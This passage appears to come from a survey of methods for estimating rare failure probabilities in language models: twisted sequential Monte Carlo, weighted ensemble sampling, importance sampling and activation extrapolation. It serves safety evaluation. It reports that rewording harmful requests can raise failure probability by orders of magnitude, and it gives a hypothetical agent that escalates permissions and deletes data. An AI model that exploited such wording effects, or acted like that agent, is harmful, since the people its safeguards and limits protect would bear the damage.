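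Twisted sequential Monte Carlo has the same limitation if its proposal is the original model. It extends many partial responses in parallel, and at intervals copies the promising ones and drops others. A "twist function" scores how promising each partial response is. For failure estimation, the ideal twist is the probability that a partial response will end in failure, the same quantity μ(s) that defines the zero-variance Markov chain. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues learn twist functions by contrastive training. They also derive an upper bound on the target's log normalising constant, which is log p when the target is g. The bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is hard to get when failures are rare.

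Yang and colleagues tried a version that uses short look-ahead simulations instead of a learned twist. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain simulation, because the copies soon descended from only a few beginnings. The experiment didn't test learned twists, which need failing examples for training when the target is a yes-or-no failure.

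Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, try to preserve more variety. They sort partial responses into bins, using either a score or the model's internal activations, and continue about the same number from each occupied bin. If a bin has total weight W and n continuations, each continuation gets weight W/n. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, and the method needs no training. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than plain simulation on several safety tasks. If the definition of failure changes, researchers can reuse the same responses, whereas a proposal trained for the old definition may miss the new failures. The method seems best suited to failures that build up over several sentences and show early signs in the activations.

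### Random inputs

All of these methods hold the request fixed, but its wording can greatly affect the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues tested 25 rewordings of each harmful request and found that some probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, their estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower estimate may be too low, because a proposal that missed the most likely way to fail could also produce it.

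In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimate how often a language model outputs a given target token when the input is random and the model always chooses the most probable next token. Two of their methods use importance sampling with an exponentially tilted input distribution. One treats the input tokens as independent, while the other allows them to depend on each other and samples them with a Markov chain.

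Their other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different inputs. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in the same setting. It explains that the result can be biased because the method makes the two parts uncorrelated, but recombining them is valid only if they are independent. Unlike the variance of an importance-sampling estimate, this bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

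### What the successful tests had in common

The successful importance-sampling tests relied on random choices whose probabilities the analyst could read and change, but the rest of the system could remain closed. O'Kelly and colleagues treated the driving software as a black box because they only needed to change the traffic around it. But neither steering nor Iterative Unalignment can be used on a language model that returns only text, without probabilities or access to its parameters. In a world model written as a probabilistic program, the analyst can read and change the probabilities of the program's own random choices. If the AI system under test also makes random choices, the analyst must either change their probabilities too or leave them at their nominal values.

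The searches also needed a signal that improved before the first failure, such as time to collision or the log-probability of a token. For a complicated failure, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition as the surrogate. If an AI agent fails by gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, the surrogate could reward any delete command. Many of the resulting runs would be harmless, which wastes computation, but the surrogate would not reward one kind of deletion more than another. A surrogate that misses some failures is more dangerous, because the penalty can't recover them. In a small test, they trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it for related events. The error grew both when other words also counted as failures and when the failure required further words.

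Importance sampling worked better on failures with few distinct causes. A single token can follow a huge number of beginnings, but raising its probability helps with all of them. When the failure required three tokens, the reduction in runs reached 2,090-fold if they had to appear in a fixed order, but only 196-fold if they could appear in any order and the proposal had to cover all six. The driving proposal could only shift and reshape one distribution for each input, so it was poorly suited to covering several unrelated kinds of accident.

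The evidence that these methods work comes only from cases where researchers could calculate p another way. They checked the driving test down to about 10⁻⁵ with over a million plain runs, but the tests on harmful answers only to about 10⁻⁴. They could check estimates near 10⁻⁹ where the failure was a single token, because the model outputs that token's probability at every step. The most convincing results therefore concern failures whose cause the researchers had specified in advance. Yang and colleagues say further progress requires realistic failures with equally precise reference values.
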